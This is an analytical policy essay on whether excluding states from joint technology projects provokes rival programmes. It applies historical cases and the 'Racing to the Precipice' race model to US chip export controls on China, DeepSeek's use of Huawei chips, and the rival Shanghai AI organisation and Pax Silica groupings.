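China had a similar experience with satellite navigation. In 2003 it joined Galileo, the European Union's alternative to the American GPS, and promised €200 million. The EU then kept it out of decisions about security and out of the encrypted service for governments, and gave Chinese companies only minor contracts. In late 2006 China announced that its own system, BeiDou, would offer a public service, and it began expanding the system towards worldwide coverage, which it reached in 2020. China had already approved BeiDou in 1994 and launched two test satellites in 2000, before the Galileo agreement. Disappointment with Galileo may have made China more ambitious, but even without it, China's armed forces would probably have wanted a signal that no foreign government could switch off. The rivalry caused problems for Europe, because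 China chose frequencies that overlapped with those of Galileo's encrypted service, and the two sides argued about them for years.

Britain's atomic bomb is an older case, and the excluded state was an ally. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the war, and their government expected the sharing to continue, but Congress ended it with the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. Many members of Congress did not know of the wartime promises to Britain, and the arrest of a British physicist for spying for the Soviet Union had strengthened the case for secrecy. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, and Britain tested it in 1952. Here too the work had begun before the exclusion, since ministers had approved in December 1945 a reactor to make plutonium. Britain regained American cooperation in 1958, the year after it tested a hydrogen bomb. Its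 own weapons had made it a more useful partner, and it later bought American missiles to carry its warheads.

These well-known cases make the danger look greater than it is, because people remember the excluded states that built something. Canada had also taken part in the wartime project and had its own reactor, but it did not build a bomb after the 1946 act cut it off as well. After Britain voted to leave the EU, Brussels excluded it from the secure parts of Galileo. In 2018 the British government paid for plans for a national satellite navigation system, but it cancelled them two years later because of the cost, which officials had put at £3 billion to £5 billion.

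The 1993 settlement with Russia also excluded India. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported that India, having lost the Russian technology, approved about $108 million to develop its own engine and test it by the end of 1998. India first flew its own engine of this kind successfully in January 2014.

| State | What it was kept out of | What it had already | Substitute within reach | Result |
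|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Space Station | A station plan from 1992 | None that it controlled | Finished its own station in 2022 |
| China | Galileo's secure service | Two test satellites | GPS, under American control | Finished BeiDou in 2020 |
| Britain | American nuclear work, 1946 | Trained scientists and a reactor plan | No formal American guarantee until 1949 | Tested a bomb in 1952 |
| India | Russian engine technology, 1993 | Its own rockets | Finished Russian engines | Flew its own engine in 2014 |
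| Canada | American nuclear work, 1946 | Trained scientists and a reactor | Protection by its allies | Built no bomb |
| Britain | Galileo's secure service | No system of its own | GPS, from a close ally | Cancelled its plans in 2020 |

The states that built a rival all had engineers, a programme under way and governments willing to pay for years. They also thought the technology too important to depend on someone else for it. Canada had the engineers but did not want nuclear weapons, and Britain could rely on GPS in 2020. Cost and the availability of a cheaper way to take part also matter. South Korea, which has never been a partner in the Space Station, paid Russia to take an astronaut there in 2008 and has not built its own station.

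Six cases are too few to show how often exclusion leads to a rival, and governments rarely admit that pride or a grievance influenced them. The Indian case also shows that withholding technology can delay a state by many years, even if the state eventually succeeds. And a sufficiently ambitious government may build its own system even when others welcome it into theirs. India signed the Artemis Accords in 2023 and sent an astronaut to the International Space Station in 2025, but still plans to have its own station by 2035.

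## Why excluding a state could speed up or slow down an AI race

The states that built rivals to the Space Station, Galileo or the American bomb already had engineers, money and a programme when others shut them out. China has all three in AI, so it would probably keep building AI if excluded, but the record in space doesn't show whether it would go faster or take less care. Excluding a state from a joint project or from the supply of advanced chips can put the leader further ahead, which leaves more time for precautions. But it can also make the excluded state more afraid of the leader, and so more willing to take risks to overtake it.

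### What an excluded state can do

An excluded state can accept its position, try to catch up, found a rival institution, or combine these approaches. Its choice depends on its resources and how much it fears the leader. A small country that trusts the leading AI state could buy access to its models and spend its money elsewhere, just as Britain settled for American GPS. A large country that expects the leader to use AI against it has a strong reason to catch up, even if doing so is very expensive.

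Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects a rival state that cannot catch up to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalation, which could mean espionage, cyberattacks, a blockade or even strikes. A lead too large to close might stop the rival from racing, but it could also make an attack more likely.

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) applies its title term to cases where a dissatisfied coalition uses one international institution to challenge the rules or practices of another. The challengers need not be members of the body they challenge. They can move to an existing forum that suits them better, as rich countries did when they took patent rules from the World Intellectual Property Organization into the talks that created the WTO. They can also create a new one. Germany, which thought the International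 Energy Agency too attached to fossil fuels, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. The United States resisted, but by January 2013 it and all but two of the older agency's other members had signed up.

Challengers need an outside option, meaning a usable alternative that would serve their interests. Powerful states have more of these than weak ones. Morse and Keohane expect an institution to adapt when challengers credibly threaten to use an outside option, unless someone with a veto blocks the change, as any WTO member can. Morse and Keohane do not claim to explain or predict such contests, so their work helps describe a rival AI body but not forecast one.

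An excluded state could quickly set up a rival forum for AI rules, which needs little more than a treaty, some staff and willing members. Building rival frontier models could take years because it requires chips, electricity and researchers. A rival forum alone would not necessarily speed up anyone's research, but it could weaken safety rules if states could choose whichever forum was less strict.

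If the United States excluded its allies from its AI project, Belfield suggests, they could combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He doubts that they would do so, because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence. But the possibility gives the allies some bargaining power, much as Morse and Keohane would expect.

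### A race between two teams

A simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) helps show the trade-off between lead and fear. In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability score and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

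A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader has chosen safety level s.

- If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which the follower values at 1 − e. It can expect s(1 − e).
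- If the follower wants to win, it has to make up the gap D by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. Its expected value is then just under s − D as well.
- The follower therefore gains by cutting precautions if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity (D/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and almost 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

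Armstrong and colleagues did not write about excluding states, so applying their model to exclusion is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a state that expects no share in the benefits of a rival's AI has more reason to fear the rival's success. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured enmity on the model's scale.

| Case | Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Chance of disaster |
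|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Exclusion raises enmity only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| Exclusion raises enmity and doubles the lead | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Exclusion doubles the lead and enmity stays the same | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Excluding a state makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Here enmity rises by 60 per cent, so the lead has to grow from 0.2 to more than 0.32.

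Exclusion would probably also reduce what each side knows about the other. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can add to the danger. Suppose the capability of each of two teams is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. Their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, 67 per cent if both know both capabilities, and 78 per cent if each knows only its own, as two secretive states would. However, secrecy becomes safer than openness when skill counts for much more than risk-taking.

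Adding a third team also raises the chance of disaster in this example, from 67 to 75 per cent if every team's capability is public. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour encouraging teams to merge. This supports admitting a state that would otherwise race alone, but it equally supports merging the companies of allied states while excluding a rival.

The model leaves out much of what governments would do. A follower in the model can only cut precautions, whereas a real one could also spend more, steal the leader's work, attack the leader or negotiate. An excluded state that doubled its budget would shrink the lead that exclusion was supposed to create. The race in the model also ends with the first AI, although a careless loser could build a second one a year later that does great harm. The leader uses all of its spare time for safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin.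 A real government or company might use that time to get further ahead.

### The case for a closed coalition

Belfield argues for keeping China out. He proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies build frontier AI together, with the American government making the final decisions. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share costs in return for limited access. He rejects the Space Station as a model because it lacked significant military uses, and he thinks the risk of espionage makes a joint AI project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

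He compared this project with a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. He ranked it first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements.

His main argument is that a clear lead reduces the pressure to cut corners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same argument in 2024, writing that part of a "healthy lead" could be used for safety when it mattered most. The heads of some AI companies also want democracies to stay ahead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that year of turning their AI superiority into a "durable advantage". According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), Sam Altman of OpenAI has linked a more democratic world to democracies developing AGI first.

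*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this thinking to the expectation that AI will soon automate AI research. The leader's AI would then improve itself faster than anyone else's, so a lead of a few months when automation begins could become permanent. AI companies also have a commercial interest in this argument. OpenAI, for instance, has cited competition with China when opposing limits on its use of copyrighted material.

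A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that the United States would, because the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether the most powerful systems would do what people intend. American companies also compete with one another, so none of them can slow down just because Chinese firms are months behind. Export controls alone don't solve this problem, but Belfield's plan addresses it by gradually merging the companies into one project, mainly by selling that project the best chips first.

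A leader in an AI race can use its lead to study its most capable model for longer before building the next one. Some researchers think slowing down gains little because safety work advances mainly by studying more capable models, but that reasoning supports using a lead this way rather than racing at full speed.

The risk of theft is another reason to exclude a rival from a joint project. But keeping out a rival's engineers does not stop hackers. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, which is needed to resist organised criminals or disloyal staff. Secrets can also leak through allies. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the secrets of the American bomb to the Soviet Union, was a citizen of Britain, an American ally. Belfield would respond by putting the computers in the United States under the protection of its security services.

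Supporters of a closed coalition also worry that nobody could verify whether a rival was keeping an agreement. If China could cheat undetected, keeping it behind would look safer than trusting it. Belfield wants agreements with adversaries, but only once the allied project is running and could host inspections.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think the checking could start sooner. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor any group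 of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use and informants.

This is a serious answer for large training runs, because they need thousands of specialised chips that few factories can make. It is weaker for research on better algorithms, where the plan relies on interviews and whistleblowers. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so the checks might work only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead, that inspections could expose secrets and that governments do not yet want it.

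By one estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, which is close to Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead. The lead therefore leaves little time for safety work, unless exclusion lengthens it.

### How a bid for sole advantage could backfire

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions of those who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and the second is that other states know this. A rival would then see a project that excluded it as a threat to its survival. If the rival could steal the project's work, it would keep pace and the exclusion would fail. If it could not, it would have a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

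They see only three ways to avoid this. The rival might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then the leader would not need to race against it. The leader might hide its project, but that is hard when the project needs so much electricity and so many chips. Or the rival might expect a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close to leave time for precautions.

The argument is strong against a bid for total superiority, but it applies less to the more common aim of keeping a general lead in technology, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a different policy. Export controls could serve either aim, and the excluded state has to guess which.

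War also looks less likely than the theory implies. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not destroy the programme, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. They think the danger of war would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI improving itself very quickly, and would also rise in a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that had fallen behind regularly attacked, but the players didn't face the consequences of a real war. States are more likely to respond with theft and cyberattacks, which don't require declaring war.

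The two sides of the debate also disagree about what a state gains by racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case for racing, present it as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma fits better. The numbers in both papers only rank the outcomes by preference.

| What the two states do | Payoffs in the case for racing | Payoffs according to Katzke and Futerman |
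|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, a state does better by racing whatever the other state does. In the right-hand column, it does better by holding back if the other holds back too, and should race only if it expects the other to race. The results differ because the columns use different values for winning alone. Katzke and Futerman give it a low value because the winner might face a war, lose control of its AI, or see a small group use the technology to seize power at home. Someone who thinks these dangers are unlikely will prefer the middle column.

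Even a trust dilemma can end in a race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of superintelligence if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. If inspections could cut the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, the United States would do better to hold back. Excluding China would make inspections harder to arrange if it also ended the contacts through which the two states could negotiate them.

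Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that racing also puts speed before control. By their definition, a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own AI development and tries to slow its competitors. Excluding a rival serves only the second aim, so a government could restrict China's access to chips and still regulate its own companies strictly. In American politics the two aims have tended to go together, because opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, argue that rules would help competitors.

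### Whether China is racing

Arguments about how to win a race with China assume that China is in one. Rendall and colleagues think the idea of a race is mostly American. They find no clear sign that China, at least in public, is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-led the World Internet Conference's paper, who calls the story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies based on the story. The US government has not acted consistently on it, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

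Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also judged in 2025 that no race to AGI had begun, but this adds little independent support, because they wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall. Other evidence suggests that a race may be under way. The head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called AGI its primary objective, and Rendall and colleagues themselves cite a 2025 news report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. A government racing in secret would also avoid saying so.

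China's apparent restraint is hard to interpret for another reason. Chinese leaders may not want a race, in which case exclusion may provoke the one it is meant to prevent. Or China may lack the chips to compete at the frontier, in which case exclusion is working. Both could be true. Rendall and colleagues' most persuasive point is that, whatever China intends now, it may conclude that it has to race if American leaders keep insisting, in President Trump's words, that "whoever wins AI, wins".

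### What the leader could offer a state it keeps out

A leader can keep a state out of a project and still give it less reason to fear the result. In the race model, a believable promise to share the benefits and leave the follower alone would hold down enmity. The model's safest result came when enmity was held down and the lead doubled.

According to Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner proposes a deal of this kind. The United States would promise China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if China accepted limits on the spread of the technology. But he would make the offer only once the United States was clearly going to win. By then both sides would have spent years cutting precautions, and China would have its strongest motive for sabotage. An earlier offer would do more good, though the leading country might have to give up some of its advantage to make it.

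Making the promise believable is harder, since a state with overwhelming power could break it. Belfield thinks a project with several allies would reassure a rival more than a purely American one, because secretly persuading all the allies to join a surprise attack would be hard. He also suggests sending the rival edited versions of the project's risk assessments and test results.

Safety research is easier to share. No state gains if a rival loses control of a dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while the two countries had missiles aimed at each other. A state that received a method for controlling AI could test it on its own models rather than trust the sender.

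## What exclusion and rival groupings have done in AI since 2022

Since 2022 the United States has limited the chips that China can buy, and China has ended up with a small fraction of the computing power the United States has. Chinese companies still release models only about half a year behind the best American ones. The Chinese government now restricts purchases of chips that the United States is willing to sell. The two countries lead competing groups of states. They have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but had not put that agreement into operation by mid-November 2026.

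### What Washington restricted and what it allowed back

The US export controls of October 2022 covered the fastest AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that stayed just within the limit. A year later Washington lowered the limit, which ruled out the H800 and left China with the much weaker H20. DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model on just over 2,000 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei adds DeepSeek-optimized inference support for its Ascend AI GPUs*. China's complaint to the WTO about the controls brought it no relief.

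President Trump changed course in December 2025, when he said that approved Chinese companies could buy the H200, a chip older than Nvidia's best but far stronger than the H20. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January. Nvidia could ship China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which also faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

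By then China was limiting imports itself. It had blocked the H20 in 2025, and in April 2026 no H200s had arrived because the two governments disagreed about the terms, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026). In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The two figures must cover different sales, since dividing the first by the second gives only $4,000 a chip. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments.

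The day before, the US Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China and some 20 other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies there can avoid this by reporting what they do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the department's reason, "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" from those five countries. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so nobody can yet tell how much rented computing China will lose.

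American officials disagreed about how far to go. The Commerce Department noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, its official in charge of export controls, had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that the same rule formally repealed President Biden's much broader scheme for controlling chip sales worldwide, which the government had never enforced. The United States has loosened some controls and tightened others within a year, which makes their effects harder to trace.

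### What the controls did to Chinese chips

An AI chip needs very small transistors to calculate and very fast memory beside them to supply the data. China has trouble making both. Without the most advanced machines for printing circuits, SMIC, its leading chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. China's memory makers are about two generations behind.

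Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks computing power, measures chip output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. It expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to make about 5.9 million, or 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output would be under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also estimates that about 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use Korean memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and that this supply will run out during the year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

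Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of the same chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts it at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI got the figure mainly by working out how much electricity the site can use from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and then estimating which chips Huawei had available. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* concludes that China has enough electricity for such centres but not enough chips. Most of the chips at Horinger appear to be Ascend 910Cs. A teardown of that model found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so even one of China's largest sites probably depends on foreign parts.

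Comparing two sites reveals little about whole countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. That ratio of about seven to one is half the ratio between Colossus 2 and Horinger, but still very large.

China would be further behind without smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China also gets round the chip controls by renting computing power abroad. According to a ServerNews summary in Russian, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of a million H100s abroad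 that year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. It expected chips of American design to provide about 65 per cent of China's computing power in 2027. The forecast predates the November rule on rented computing.

### What DeepSeek showed

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, along with data from real use. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reports that the software already handles large-scale user traffic. Chinese companies can therefore serve a good model to the public on Chinese chips, which few people would have expected in 2022.

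At DeepSeek's prices, each Huawei card earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour, roughly 37 per cent of what a competing card earned, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*. The newspaper points out that DeepSeek did not disclose what the cards or their electricity cost, so its data are not enough to work out which is cheaper to use.

Running a model is also easier for Huawei's chips than training one. The speed at which a model writes its answer depends mostly on memory, and the 950DT can move data to and from memory half as fast as Nvidia's GB200. Reading a long question depends on raw calculation, where the Huawei card was about three times slower. Training depends on raw calculation most of all, so, as TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* cautions, the figures don't show that DeepSeek could train a frontier model on Huawei chips.

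Much of the improvement came from better software. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote the basic routines for Huawei's hardware and spread the model across 64 cards instead of 32. Each card's output rose from about 2,500 to 6,800 tokens (pieces of words) a second. A company that could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had little reason to do this work, so this is fairly good evidence that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to adapt.

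### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the leading Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the leading American ones, although American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for training. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a commentator's digest of recent research, the institute would expect a lead of about 13 months from the difference in computing power alone. It attributes most of the difference between the expected and estimated leads to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one.

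China denies that its companies distil American models on a large scale, and the 13 months are the think tank's calculation, so it's uncertain how much distillation has reduced the American lead. But if the calculation is roughly right, American companies halved their lead by selling access to their models, which export controls on chips can't prevent.

The gap between American and Chinese models also varies by skill, so a single number of months can't fully describe it. American and British government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the newest American models on cybersecurity tasks. But for a foreign government that wants to run a model on its own computers, without depending on an American company, a Chinese model will often be the best choice.

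### Slowed, pushed towards self-reliance, or both

The controls have clearly slowed China's chipmaking, because engineers can trace the shortage to particular machines and memory chips that China cannot buy. Their effect on Chinese models is less certain. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributed Chinese laboratories' shortage of computing power partly to the controls and partly to limited capital (Chan, 2026). Goldman Sachs projected that the largest American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for the largest Chinese ones. The United States would therefore probably have led in computing power even without the controls. It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to money, because Chinese companies would have spent more if they could have bought better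 chips.

China's drive for its own chips predates the controls. The government set up a national fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018. Demand changed after 2022, when Chinese internet companies could no longer buy the best American chips and so had a reason to try Huawei's. Demand for Huawei's chips surged in April 2026, when DeepSeek released a model adapted to the Ascend 950. Government directives also increased demand. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Reuters report that regulators told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

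Beijing restricted the H200 even after Washington partly relaxed the controls. If the controls alone were driving self-reliance, relaxing them should have weakened the drive. The chips waiting in Hong Kong have, on paper, about two-thirds of the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026, and a government whose main aim was to catch up quickly would have let them in. Beijing may fear that Washington will cut off supplies again, in which case the controls have had a lasting effect that a partial reversal can't undo. Or it may simply want to protect Huawei's market, as it might have done without any controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the second motive, attributing the "paucity of orders" for H200s to China's wish to build its own chips.

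Beijing's choice also left an American argument untested. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale did not happen, so it remains unclear how fast Chinese laboratories could catch up if they had enough chips.

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls, and even its actual computing power is hard to measure. The Institute for Progress put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including what Chinese companies rent abroad, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million. Because both the total and the share brought in by smugglers are so uncertain, precise claims about how many months the controls set China back deserve little trust.

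The chip shortage holds China back now, while any benefits of self-reliance will probably come later. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. India flew its own cryogenic rocket engine about 20 years after it lost access to Russia's technology, and the chip controls are only four years old.

Supporters and opponents of the controls both say the record supports them. Anthropic, whose products compete with Chinese models, argues that tighter controls would give democracies a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a "neck-and-neck" race. Chinese commentators predict that more restrictions will only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Spending is one measure of racing, and some analyses put spending growth in 2026 at above 80 per cent for the largest Chinese companies and roughly 76 per cent for the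 largest American ones. On these estimates, Chinese spending is growing only slightly faster than American spending, and from a much lower base.

The race model assumes that the leader uses its whole lead to take precautions, which looks doubtful here. After meeting President Xi in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

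### The Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica

On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The founders include China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, but no member of the G7. Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025, started with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026.

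| | Shanghai organisation | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | China | United States |
| Size in mid-2026 | 29 founding members | 24 signatories |
| Form | An intergovernmental organisation with its own headquarters | Non-binding declarations |
| Main subject | Cooperation on AI and its global governance | Supplies of chips, AI technology and minerals |
| The leader's account | A partner for countries that want to build their own AI | Protection against suppliers that use their position to apply pressure |
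| Main criticism | Few clear commitments | No public plan |

China presents the organisation as open to all and faithful to the UN. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". António Guterres attended the signing. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that outside analysts see it as a body for developing countries that stand apart from Western arrangements such as the G7's work on AI and the EU's AI Act. At a closed discussion that Brookings co-hosted in July, some participants dismissed it as largely an optics exercise, noting that it had no Western members and few African ones, though by The Next Web's count ten of the founders are African.

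The State Department has described Pax Silica as a way to reduce "coercive dependencies" and denied that it aimed to isolate any one country. Its November text, the San Francisco Declaration, makes that denial harder to believe. The declaration, which the United States signed with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, calls for joint action against "non-market policies and practices" (VOA, 2026), a phrase American officials normally use about China. The signatories also promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings".

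The Brookings participants had doubts about Pax Silica too, because it had published no framework or roadmap. Pax Silica's first funding round offers three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through Panama's ports.

Pax Silica deals with supply chains, and the Shanghai organisation with governance and help for poorer countries, so they compete mainly for governments' loyalty. Kazakhstan has joined both. Indonesia and Brazil helped to found the Shanghai organisation, and four months later Washington put them on its list of countries that need licences for advanced chips. Singapore is on the same list, although it was one of Pax Silica's first members and the State Department had announced the day before that it had signed the San Francisco Declaration. Joining the American group has therefore not guaranteed a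 country American technology. The Brookings participants also reported that many Pax Silica governments wanted reassurance about access to American models after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

China could exploit that worry, but it has few chips to offer. Huawei can't meet demand at home, let alone supply 28 other countries. China can, however, give its partners models that they can download and run without anyone's permission. The Brookings discussion suggested that these models had already helped them more than China's diplomatic promises had.

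### Whether China would have founded it anyway

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica began, so it can't have been a reply to that. But the proposal came after nearly three years of chip controls, and after Western governments had set up a network of AI safety institutes that did not include China. Both may have strengthened the case for the organisation in Beijing.

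China's past behaviour suggests that it would have wanted such a body anyway. It led the founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, even though nobody was denying it access to finance. It did, however, think its voting share in the older international banks was too small. Other governments had not shut it out of AI governance generally, either. It takes part in the committee that writes international AI standards, and two Chinese experts sit on the UN's scientific panel. A Shanghai organisation gives China the leading role, which it could not get in those bodies.

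The membership looks more like a result of the rivalry. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the infrastructure bank as founders, despite American objections. China presented the Shanghai organisation in much the same way, but no G7 country joined. Over those ten years Western governments had come to see Chinese technology as a security problem, and the chip controls were part of that change. As with China's space station, exclusion probably influenced who joined the Chinese venture more than whether China started one.

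### Talking while the controls stay in place

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, and AI came up each time. In Beijing in May they agreed that their governments would hold talks on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed to this two months before the signing of the Shanghai organisation's agreement, which contradicts Chinese commentators' later claim that Washington had sought the talks out of alarm at the organisation's success.

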